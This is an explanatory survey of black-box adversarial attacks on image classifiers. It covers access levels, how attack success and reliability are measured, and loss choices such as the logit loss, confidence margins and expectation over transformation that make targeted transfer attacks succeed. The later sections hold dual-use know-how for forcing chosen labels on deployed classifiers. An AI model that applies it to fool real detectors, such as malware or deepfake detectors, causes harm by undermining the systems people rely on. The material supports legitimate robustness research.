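# Black-box adversarial attacks on classifiers: forcing a chosen label and succeeding reliably

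## What a black-box attacker knows and wants

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that the classifier under attack, called the victim, gives it a wrong label. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the victim's internals and has to work from the answers it returns or from other models that resemble it.

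Adversarial attacks are older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the demonstrations on simple spam filters to 2004 and the first effective gradient methods against neural networks to 2013. Those 2013 methods needed full access to the model. Many deployed classifiers can be reached only through an interface that reveals much less, and black-box researchers study how much an attacker can still do with that limited access.

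### Scores, labels and small changes

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel of a colour picture (red, green and blue). A neural network turns the list x into one raw score z_j for each label j. A last step, softmax, then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_j(x) = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

People usually read p_j(x) as the probability of label j, although softmax does not guarantee that this probability is accurate. The output label f(x) is the label with the highest score. For example, if a three-label classifier scores a photograph of a cat at 0.60 for "cat", 0.38 for "lynx" and 0.02 for "bus", it outputs "cat".

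An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier labels it incorrectly. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, reproduce the best-known case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with a score of 57.7% and an altered copy, which looks the same to a human, "gibbon" with a score of 99.3%.

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes have such large effects. One explanation is that tiny changes add up when there are many of them. Zhang and Li give the example of a linear classifier that multiplies ten input numbers by weights of +1 or −1 and sums the results. Their starting input gives a sum of −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for class 1. Moving each number by 0.5 in the direction that raises the sum adds 10 × 0.5 = 5, and the probability rises to 88%. A photograph has many thousands of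 numbers, so each one can move far less. But Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, point out that attacks which alter only a few pixels also work, so accumulation cannot fully explain the effect.

To say that a change is small, one needs a distance between the original x and the altered x′. Two are standard:

- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √(Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)²).
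- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, ‖x′ − x‖_∞ = max_i |x′_i − x_i|.

In the ten-number example, the L-infinity distance is 0.5 and the L2 distance is about 1.58. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

A common budget for images is an L-infinity distance of ε = 16/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. This budget lets an attacker raise or lower each colour value by at most 16 steps, about 6% of the full range. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, and attacks typically change nearly all of them.

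If every value in a colour picture changes by 16/255, the L-infinity distance is 16/255 at any image size, but the L2 distance is about 3.5 for 32 by 32 pixels and about 24 for 224 by 224. For this reason, Li and colleagues say L-infinity is often preferred when image sizes vary. They also warn that distances between raw pixel values may not match what a person perceives. A limit such as "ε = 0.06" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the scale of the pixel values, and even then it is only a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

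### What a query gives back

Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. Most importantly for the attacks here, a white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which gives, for every number in the input at once, the direction to push it and how strongly the output will respond. The makers of the panda image used the gradient. Black-box access, in the NIST definition, means minimal knowledge or none, perhaps with the ability to send queries. (A query is one input sent to the victim, together with the answer.) Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

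The term "black-box" covers several levels of access. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, sorts the attacks by whether the attacker can query the victim classifier before the final attempt and by how much information each answer gives. The table compares these levels with white-box access.

| Access | Answer to one query | What the attacker lacks, compared with white-box access |
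|---|---|---|
| Full scores | A score for every label | The exact gradient, which the attacker can only estimate by comparing answers |
| Top-k scores | The k highest scores and their labels | The gradient, and any score for the target label while it ranks below k |
| Label only | The top label | The gradient and all scores, so most small changes produce no visible effect |
| No queries | None | All feedback from the victim |

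Suppose an attacker wants the cat photograph to be labeled "bus" and finds a change that raises the "bus" score from 0.02 to 0.05. If the classifier returns every score, the attacker sees the improvement and builds on it. If it returns only the top two, the attacker sees the "cat" and "lynx" scores shift a little but can't see the "bus" score. With three labels, the attacker could calculate that score by subtracting the other two from 1, but this doesn't work with a thousand labels. If the classifier returns only the top label, the attacker sees "cat" both before and after the change and can't tell that it helped.

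Even an attacker who sees the full scores must still estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to nudge each input number up and then down and compare the scores, which takes two queries per number. One estimate for a 224 by 224 colour picture therefore takes 301,056 queries, while a white-box attacker needs only one pass forward and back through the network. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons an attacker may have few queries. The query budget, written Q, is the largest number of queries allowed for one attack.

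Real systems exist at every level. Suya and colleagues mention a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "mismatch", and a malware writer who cannot query the detector on the victim's machine. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, so scores for all of them would be of little use to ordinary customers, and models from the company Clarifai return at most 200. Top-k access is therefore probably the usual case for commercial services, yet the survey found only one attack designed for it. The team built a second, a targeted attack that uses only the top score. It clearly beat the first but mostly lost to an existing attack that used no scores at all. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so this result reflects how little work had gone into top-k attacks by 2023. The table is ordered by how much information the attacker has, which doesn't always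 match how well published attacks perform.

An attack also depends on what the attacker has before the first query. An attacker who can't query the victim normally uses a surrogate, a stand-in model to which they have full access. In this approach, called a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on the surrogate and hopes it also works on the victim. Success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. Suya and colleagues found that in the most-studied setting, the attacker has surrogates trained on the victim's own data or on data like it. They think a real attacker is more likely to have plenty of data that is only roughly similar, a setting that few studies have examined. Much of the "black-box" literature therefore concerns attackers who already have fairly good information about the victim.

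### Any wrong label, or one in particular

Let y be the true label of x, and suppose the victim gets it right to begin with. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds an x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A targeted attack fixes a label t ≠ y in advance and succeeds only if

f(x′) = t and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

From here on, a "targeted" attack is one that aims for a particular wrong label, as in most recent work on image classifiers. Older papers can use the word differently. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), a targeted attack is aimed at particular samples, such as one specific spam email, whatever the wrong label may be. *Wild Patterns* (2017) keeps that usage and calls the choice of a wrong label "error specificity".

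Forcing the label "bus" on the cat photograph is harder than causing an error of any kind, and the scores give a rough idea of how much harder. To cause an error, an attacker only has to raise "lynx" above "cat", which takes a shift of a little more than 0.11 from one score to the other. To force "bus", the attacker has to raise it above both, which requires more than a third of the total, so its score must rise from 0.02 by more than 0.31. The difference between the two goals is larger in the raw scores, which the network computes before softmax. There, "cat" leads "lynx" by ln(0.60/0.38), about 0.46, and leads "bus" by ln(0.60/0.02), about 3.4.

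The targeted attacker also has to beat a competing label. An attack that only lowers the score for "cat" tends to raise the score for "lynx", because "lynx" is already close behind. If the scores become 0.30 for "cat", 0.65 for "lynx" and 0.05 for "bus", the untargeted attacker has succeeded. The targeted attacker, who wants "bus", must now overtake "lynx", which is further ahead than "cat" was.

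Scores do not measure distance, and a tiny change to the pixels in some odd direction might make a classifier label a cat as a bus. The general argument does not depend on scores, though. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not every untargeted success produces the chosen label. The smallest change that causes any error is the smallest change that forces the easiest wrong label, so targeted attacks can match untargeted ones only when the chosen label is the easiest. In practice they usually do worse, and *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) lists a lower success rate among their drawbacks.

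When a classifier has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. If the only outputs are "malicious" and "benign", a malicious file that avoids the first label must receive the second. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) notes that many security classifiers have only two labels. The direction of the error may still matter a great deal. In the malware example of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. But a "targeted" success rate against a two-label detector should be compared with untargeted results on photographs, since the attacker had no third label to avoid.

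### What makes an attack reliable

One adversarial panda proves that an attack can work. An attacker with a particular image and a particular goal wants to know how likely it is to work this time. The literature has no standard definition of reliability for attacks. The one adopted here is the probability that the attack meets its goal within both budgets:

R(ε, Q) = Pr[ f(x′) = t, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and at most Q queries ]

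For an untargeted attack, f(x′) ≠ y replaces f(x′) = t. A probability needs something that varies, and anyone who quotes a figure for R should say which of these did:

- **The input.** Some images lie close to a boundary between labels and others lie far from it.
- **The target label.** For the cat photograph, "lynx" is a much easier target than "bus".
- **The attack's random choices.** Many attacks try random changes or start from a random point, so two runs on the same image can end differently.
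- **The victim.** An example that fools one model may fail on another. Zhang and Li report that transfer works better between models with similar architectures.
- **Processing of the input.** A service may resize or compress an image, and a camera adds its own angle and lighting. Zhang and Li note that rotation, shifting or a change of light can easily restore the correct label.

An attack's average success rate doesn't show whether retrying will help. Suppose an attack succeeds in 80% of attempts. If each attempt on each image has an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 99.2% of the time, provided that Q is large enough for all three. If the attack instead always works on 80% of images and never on the rest, retrying makes no difference.

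Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) use "reliable" differently in the subtitle of *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that attacks which see only the label suit real systems, need less knowledge than transfer attacks and hold up better against simple defences. These are reasons to expect a high R across different victims, but they don't measure it. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image whose label already meets the attacker's goal and moves towards the original, so only the distance is in question. The authors score it by the median squared L2 distance across images. This median can be low even if many images in the worse half never get within a given ε.

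Kuppa, Grzonkowski and Lekhac (2018), in *Enabling Trust in Deep Learning Models*, consider dependability for a deployed service. One of the goals they set for an attacker is "persistence of attack", meaning that the attack must still work after the owner retrains or replaces the victim. In the terms above, this is variation in the victim over time, which a test against one frozen model doesn't measure, however many images it includes.

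A third usage of "reliability" is nearly the opposite of the one adopted here, since it refers to the reliability of the attacked system, which the attacker wants to lower. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, contrast targeted attacks with "reliability attacks", which maximise prediction error without aiming for a particular label, so that the system looks unreliable.

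That resembles what security researchers call an availability attack, in which the attacker tries to make a system useless to the people who depend on it. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021) gives the example of a spam filter that produces so many false positives that legitimate users can no longer rely on it. In 2014 Biggio and colleagues wrote that availability attacks on an already trained classifier were possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". That has since changed, and Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks, a kind of availability attack that needs only black-box access. They class adversarial examples separately, as violations of integrity, because the attacker makes the system produce the prediction the attacker wants. The attacks examined here are integrity violations. They don't change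 the classifier's parameters, and a highly reliable one can succeed while the classifier keeps answering everyone else correctly.

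## How success and reliability are measured

Researchers cannot observe R, the probability that an attack succeeds within its budgets, so they estimate it by running the attack on a sample of images and counting the successes. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, which means little without a stated perturbation budget and query limit. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ASR@K, the share of trials in which the attack finds, within K queries, an image that has the required label and lies within ε of the original.

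HopSkipJump, one of the attacks they ran, uses only the victim model's top label. They tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and drew a random target label for each. It succeeded in 35.5% of trials within 5,000 queries. The successful trials took a mean of 1,653.8 queries and a median of 994. Success rate, mean queries and median queries are the usual measures, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), which compares 29 query-based attacks, also reports them.

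### What each figure hides

A success rate at 5,000 queries doesn't show how many queries each success took. HopSkipJump had succeeded in 15.0% of trials after 500 queries and in 25.5% after 3,000. About 42% of its successes therefore came within 500 queries and about 28% needed more than 3,000, so rather few took close to the mean of 1,654. The median is less sensitive to a handful of very slow successes, but it doesn't show how slow they were.

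The success rate can also be the same for an attack that never works and one that works only after the query limit. *Guessing Smart* (2018) tested an older label-only attack that never succeeded within 15,000 queries. No run succeeded before 276,000 queries, and the median was 2.48 million. The attack's success rate is therefore 0% at any realistic limit, which is accurate for an attacker bound by that limit but misleading for one who has a copy of the model and can query it freely.

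One way to use the whole record is to plot the success rate against the number of queries and take the area under the curve. Yuan and colleagues divide by the limit so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

AUC@5K = (1/5000) ∫₀⁵⁰⁰⁰ ASR(q) dq

A trial that succeeds at query q contributes (5000 − q)/5000 to the area, and a failure contributes nothing. The area is therefore ASR × (1 − mean/5000), where the mean is the average number of queries in successful trials. For HopSkipJump, this is 0.355 × 0.669 = 0.2376. An attack that succeeded immediately on 24% of images and failed on the rest would score about the same, because the area combines how often an attack succeeds with how quickly. It also depends on the query limit.

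The remaining quantity is distance, the size of the perturbation. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats success rate, queries and perturbation size as three separate dimensions, and an attack can do well on one by doing worse on another. Papers on label-only attacks, like the one on the Boundary Attack, often report the median distance. Suppose the distances on five images are 1, 2, 3, 20 and 40. If the last two fall to 4 and 5, the median stays at 3, but the success rate within a distance limit of ε = 5 rises from 60% to 100%. Measuring reliability therefore requires the share of images within ε, preferably for several values of ε.

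### Charging for the failures

The most serious problem with mean queries is that papers usually compute them over successes only. HopSkipJump's failures each used up all 5,000 queries, and somebody has to pay for those. For every success there were 0.645/0.355 = 1.82 failures, so the cost per success is

1,653.8 + 1.82 × 5,000 ≈ 10,700 queries,

about six and a half times the printed mean. At the price quoted in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, $1.50 per 1,000 images sent to Google's service, that is about $16 per success instead of $2.50.

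The correction can also reverse a ranking. Yuan and colleagues ran three other label-only attacks (Tangent, Bounce and Sign-OPT) on the same ImageNet test. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Attack | Success within 5,000 queries | Mean queries, successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 35.5% | 1,653.8 | about 10,700 |
| Tangent | 33.3% | 1,480.9 | about 11,500 |
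| Bounce | 29.0% | 1,451.7 | about 13,700 |
| Sign-OPT | 6.1% | 2,248.9 | about 79,200 |

Bounce has the lowest mean query count of the four attacks but uses more queries per success than HopSkipJump or Tangent, because the mean excludes the hard images on which an attack fails. Sign-OPT looks only moderately slower than the others by the printed means.

The average number of queries per success is the right measure for an attacker who tries many images and will accept any success, but it depends on when the attacker gives up on each image. An attacker who ran HopSkipJump for only 500 queries per image would succeed 15.0% of the time, using at most 500/0.15 ≈ 3,300 queries per success. For an attacker who needs one particular image to work, quitting early doesn't help, and the success rate matters more than any average.

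Researchers have tried several fixes. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) recomputes its averages by counting every failure as 10,000 queries, the limit. The same method gives HopSkipJump a mean of about 3,812 queries when the limit is 5,000. This mean carries the same information as the area under the curve, since 1 − 3,812/5,000 is 0.2376, which equals that area. The median is useless here because more than half the trials fail, so it equals the 5,000-query limit.

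*Square Attack* (2019) reports statistics over successes, then repeats them for only the images on which every compared attack succeeded. The second method is fair between attacks but excludes the images on which they differ most. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) plots the average queries per success against the success rate, so attacks can be compared at the same rate. This seems the best of the three methods for comparing attacks, and its simplest version is to state how many queries each attack needs to reach a given rate. For example, HopSkipJump needed 1,557 queries to reach 20% and 4,043 to reach 30%.

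### Choices that move the rate

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the test setup, and the size of ε has perhaps the largest effect. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built adversarial examples on one ordinary classifier and tried them on three others. With ε = 16/255, the best of seven attacks caused some error 71.9% of the time and forced the chosen label 11.7% of the time. With ε = 4/255, the figures fell to 14.3% and 0.3%. The attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time on the original classifier, so the rates fell because the examples transferred less well to the other three.

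Wang and colleagues suspect that a high untargeted rate at a large ε partly measures plain damage to the image. A result from Suya and colleagues supports this. In one of their untargeted tests, the Square Attack's first query, which adds random noise without any feedback from the victim, succeeded on about 35% of images. Reports of untargeted rates should include such a baseline. Random noise has little chance of producing one chosen label out of a thousand, so this problem affects targeted rates much less. HopSkipJump's 35.5% is a targeted rate, but Yuan and colleagues allowed ε = 0.2 (51/255), more than three times the common budget.

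Results also vary with the choice of target label. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* draws target labels uniformly at random. This avoids favouring any label, but *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that it makes results fluctuate, since some labels are easier targets than others. The alternative is to choose by rank, for example the label the victim already scores second. How much the choice matters depends on the attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) compared the easiest and hardest labels on 100 images and found success rates of 100% for the easiest and 97% for the hardest, with averages of 1.02 and 2.20 queries. That attack succeeds so often that the label can make little difference to its success rate. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), by contrast, an attack on a single classifier of small images succeeded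 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road", so a paper that tested five hand-picked targets could report almost any rate between those two.

Most experimenters use only images that the victim already classifies correctly. Without this filter, an untargeted attack's success rate includes the victim's own mistakes. The ImageNet classifier that Yuan and colleagues attacked is right 74.4% of the time, so leaving every image unchanged would give a success rate of 25.6%. Wang and colleagues keep only images that all their models classify correctly. This tests every victim on the same images, but those images are probably easier to classify than average, and an attack may do better on the ones left out.

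Label-only attacks also need a reference image, which is an image the victim already assigns to the target label. The number of reference images is easy to overlook. When Yuan and colleagues gave their attack 30 reference images instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4% with the same ε and the same limit of 5,000 queries.

Two papers that name the same victim model, such as "ResNet-50", may have attacked different models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, notes that the widely used torchvision library has released new weights for its ResNet classifiers, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool. The benchmark recommends the newer weights.

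It also recommends saving each adversarial example as a PNG or JPG file before testing it. Attacks usually compute with fractions, but saving rounds each colour value to a whole number, so a change of 0.4 disappears. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding makes almost no difference when the distortion is large, but it can undo an attack that stops just past the boundary between two labels, since it may push the image back across. This is a problem for attacks with a tiny reported median distance. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) studied 35 attack methods and proposed searching over whole-number images from the start. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to choose how to round each value.

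The measured success rate of a transfer attack also depends on which surrogates are counted. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors that label a face image real or fake and used each as a surrogate against the others. Averaged over surrogates, their two attack methods succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time. When they took the best surrogate and method for each image, leaving out surrogates that closely resembled the victim, the rate was 64.48%. The average is closer to the odds of an attacker who gets one attempt, because that attacker can't know which surrogate will work best. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can submit dozens of candidates and needs only one to pass.

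### Unequal comparisons

Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) argue in *Back in Black* that success rates from different papers are comparable only if the attackers worked under the same constraints. Suya and colleagues reran some published comparisons to see how much this matters.

Their first case is ODS-RGF, an attack that uses surrogates to choose which changes to try on the victim. Its inventors had compared it with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates in the most obvious way. They built an example on the surrogates, submitted it to the victim, and started the Square Attack only if that example failed. They call this method Hybrid-Square.

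| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

The published attack had seemed to halve the number of queries, but against an opponent with equal resources, it needed more than ten times as many. It is unclear whether the goal in this comparison was targeted, so these numbers don't support a definite conclusion about forcing a chosen label.

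A transfer attack improves its example in iterations, each of which computes a gradient on the surrogates and adjusts the image. Papers usually run every attack for the same number of iterations, by convention 10 for untargeted attacks and often 40 for targeted ones. Suya and colleagues objected that an attacker cares about time, and that an iteration takes longer in some attacks than in others. They took 100 ImageNet images that all the victim models classified correctly, set ε = 16/255, and built examples on four surrogates together. They ran 11 attacks for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

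Against the classifier DenseNet-201, the targeted success rate of the MIDI-FGSM attack rose from under 20% at the conventional stopping point to nearly 80% when it ran longer. It reached that rate in less time than the slower Admix-FGSM attack took to finish its 40 iterations. SMIMI-FGSM rose from about 75% to about 85%. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind SMI-FGSM after 100 iterations each, but it ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead when both had equal time. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that running time depends on the hardware, and they used a single older graphics card, but the choice of machine is unlikely to explain a rise of about 60 percentage points.

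Running an attack for longer doesn't always help, and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, long before success on the victim levelled off. In an untargeted test on an adversarially trained victim (one trained on adversarial examples to resist them), success peaked after about ten iterations, while the attack kept improving by its own measure on the surrogates. MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated between 70% and 80%. The "nearly 80%" is therefore its peak, and an attacker without feedback from the victim could stop there only by luck.

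### How far to trust a percentage

A success rate from 100 images is an estimate, and another 100 images would give a different one. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of images. For 80 successes out of 100, this gives 80% ± 7.8 points. For 0 out of 100, it gives 0% to 0%, even though 100 failures don't prove that the attack can never work.

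The Wilson interval avoids this. In the form given by *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models with small samples, and slightly rearranged, it is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The extra terms pull the centre towards 50% and matter less as n grows.

| Observed success rate | 95% interval, 100 images | 95% interval, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
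| 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0.4% |
| 20% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 17.6% to 22.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 77.4% to 82.4% |
| 100% | 96.3% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

Ten times as many images make the interval only about three times narrower, except near 0% and 100%, where the gain is larger.

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples, a percentage known as its coverage. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wald interval's coverage is consistently too low, especially with small samples and high rates. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage was almost always above 95%, and the interval was only modestly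 wider. A quick alternative is to add two successes and two failures and then use the Wald formula, a method that *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) credits to Agresti and Coull. Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and this adjusted interval are all suitable for an attack success rate.

By this standard, MIDI-FGSM's rise from under 20% to nearly 80% is far outside sampling error. SMIMI-FGSM's rise from 75% to 85% is less clear, since the two Wilson intervals (66% to 82% and 77% to 91%) overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, though, because both rates come from the same 100 images. A better test looks only at the images whose outcome changed. If ten went from failure to success and none went back, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If 20 improved and ten got worse, it would do so about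 10% of the time. The published percentages fit both cases, so a paper that compares attacks should release its results for each image.

All these intervals assume independent trials, so three runs on each of 100 images can't be counted as 300 trials. Similarly, testing 1,000 images on one victim classifier gives a narrow interval for that classifier, but not for any other. Mamede and colleagues formed 3,540 pairs of surrogate and victim from only 60 detectors. They therefore recomputed their comparisons 60 times, leaving out one detector each time, and based their intervals on how much the results varied.

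## Turning the two goals into something to optimise

Experimenters compute a success rate after the attack is over. While building an example, an attacker needs a number that improves a little with each useful change. The label doesn't provide one because it changes all at once, so attackers usually use a loss, a number that falls as the classifier's scores move towards their goal. The choice of loss makes a large difference to targeted attacks. Most methods for making an attack more reliable either add a term to the loss or average it over things that may vary.

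### The targeted problem

Researchers write the problem in two ways. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that forces the target label t:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) = t, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Work on transfer attacks usually fixes the size of the change and minimises the loss L. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, state it as

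minimise L(x′, t) subject to ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε.

The condition f(x′) = t has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function g that is zero or negative exactly when the label is t, and minimise ‖x′ − x‖ + c·g(x′). A larger constant c gives more weight to reaching the label and less to keeping the change small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that works.

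With a fixed ε, the attack normally takes many small steps:

x′ ← Clip( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′, t)) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip brings any value outside the ε limit or the valid pixel range back within both. A black-box attacker takes the gradient ∇L from a surrogate or estimates it from the victim's scores.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

The standard loss for training classifiers is cross-entropy. For target t it is

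L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j e^(z_j),

and its gradient with respect to the target's raw score (also called its logit) is

∂L/∂z_t = −1 + e^(z_t) / Σ_j e^(z_j) = p_t − 1.

In the cat photograph, "bus" starts at p_t = 0.02, so the gradient is −0.98. When p_t reaches 0.99, the gradient is only −0.01. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) drop the softmax and use the logit loss, L = −z_t, whose gradient is always −1.

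Going beyond 99% matters little on the surrogate, but it helps against the victim, which is a different model. Zhao and colleagues built targeted examples on one classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, DenseNet-121. After 20 iterations, the success rate was 26.9% with cross-entropy and 29.3% with the logit loss. After 300 iterations, the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%.

A fading cross-entropy gradient, the usual explanation, can't be the whole story, because the update keeps only the gradient's sign. Making the gradient 100 times smaller should therefore change nothing. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) in effect tests this by dividing all raw scores by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 100, the cross-entropy gradient points in nearly the same direction as the logit loss gradient but is about a hundredth of the size. The two losses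 had almost identical success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, at 72.3% and 71.8%.

The direction of the gradient probably matters more. Cross-entropy also has a gradient of p_j on every other label j, and these add up to 1 − p_t. If the target "bus" has probability 0.99 and "lynx" has 0.009, "lynx" receives nine-tenths of the downward push. A higher temperature spreads that push over many labels, while the logit loss does not push down any other label. Weng and colleagues observed that under plain cross-entropy the target's lead over other labels quickly levels off, and that all the raw scores then fall together.

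Raising only the temperature T, from 1 to 5, increased the success rate from 42.7% to 77.8%. When the surrogate was VGG-16, an older design, the success rate was only 7.8% with T = 5, compared with 13.9% with the logit loss. The best setting therefore depends on the surrogate, and an attacker who can't query the victim can't directly check which setting is best.

Cross-entropy does worst on unlikely targets. When the target was the label that ranked last out of 1,000 for the original image, Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 25.1% for cross-entropy and 52.8% for the logit loss. When the target ranked second, cross-entropy did better, with 89.9% against 83.8%. Weng and colleagues later confirmed the weakness on unlikely targets (7.0% for cross-entropy against 52.4% for the logit loss), but found that cross-entropy also did worse on easy ones (77.4% against 83.7%).

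### A confidence margin

Carlini and Wagner's preferred g measures how far the strongest rival is ahead of the target:

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The confidence parameter κ sets the lead that the attack aims to give the target's raw score over the runner-up's. With κ = 0, going past the boundary between labels doesn't improve the objective. With κ = 3, the attack continues until the lead is 3, which makes the target's probability e³, or about 20, times the runner-up's. Replacing the raw scores z with probabilities in the same formula lowered the success rate of one version of the attack from 100% to 44%, with κ = 0 and randomly chosen targets on MNIST.

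To see what the margin does, take the earlier linear classifier, which has ten weights of +1 or −1, starts with a sum of −3 and outputs class 1 when the sum is positive. The attacker uses it as the surrogate and moves each input number by s in the direction that raises the sum, which adds 10s. The victim is the same except that one weight has the opposite sign. Suppose the number multiplied by that weight is 0 in the original input, so the victim's sum also starts at −3. The attack moves that number the wrong way for the victim, so the victim's sum rises by only 9s − s = 8s.

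| Change to each number | Surrogate's sum | Victim's sum | Victim's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | +0.10 | −0.52 | Still correct |
| 0.40 | +1.00 | +0.20 | Class 1 |

An attack that stops just past the surrogate's boundary fails on the victim. With κ = 1, the attack succeeds, but it has to change each number by 0.40 instead of 0.31.

The margin needed grows quickly as the models differ more. If k weights have the opposite sign, and the corresponding numbers in the original are all 0, κ must exceed 6k/(10 − 2k). This is 0.75 for one weight, 2 for two, 4.5 for three and 12 for four. With five, the victim's sum doesn't change, so no margin is large enough.

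Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data. The transfer rate between them rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. A victim defended by distillation, which means training it on another network's softened outputs, required κ = 40. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also attacked a distilled MNIST model, and its success rate peaked at nearly 98% with κ = 50. At higher κ the rate fell because such a large lead became hard to produce even on the undefended surrogate.

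The benefit seems to be smaller on harder images. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, found that raising κ improved transfer only slightly and lowered the attack's success rate on the model it was built for. *TREND* (2020) found that raising κ from 0 to 30 improved transfer but also increased the L2 and L-infinity distances.

When ε is fixed, the attacker can't get a larger margin by making a more visible change, although more iterations may still widen it. Zhao and colleagues tried the margin loss in this setting and found that raising κ generally helped up to a point and then hurt. The logit loss was better throughout. They suggest that pushing rival classes down may interfere with raising the target. But cross-entropy at T = 5 also pushes rivals down and still succeeds, so this explanation is hard to accept for every surrogate.

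### Averaging over what may vary

A margin gives some protection against any small disagreement. If the attacker knows what is likely to vary, the loss can include it directly. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation for attacks that must survive changes of angle and viewpoint. Let A be a random alteration, such as a rotation or a resize, from a distribution that the attacker chooses. The problem becomes

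minimise E_A[ L(A(x′), t) ] subject to E_A[ ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖ ] ≤ ε,

where E_A is the average over alterations. The distance is between altered images because those are what the classifier receives. In practice, the attacker averages over a few random alterations at each step.

Suppose the classifier gives "bus" a probability of 0.99 for one candidate image, but only 0.01 after a slight resize. For a second image, the probability is 0.70 both times. The average cross-entropy is 2.31 for the first image and 0.36 for the second, so the attack favours the second, which works at both sizes.

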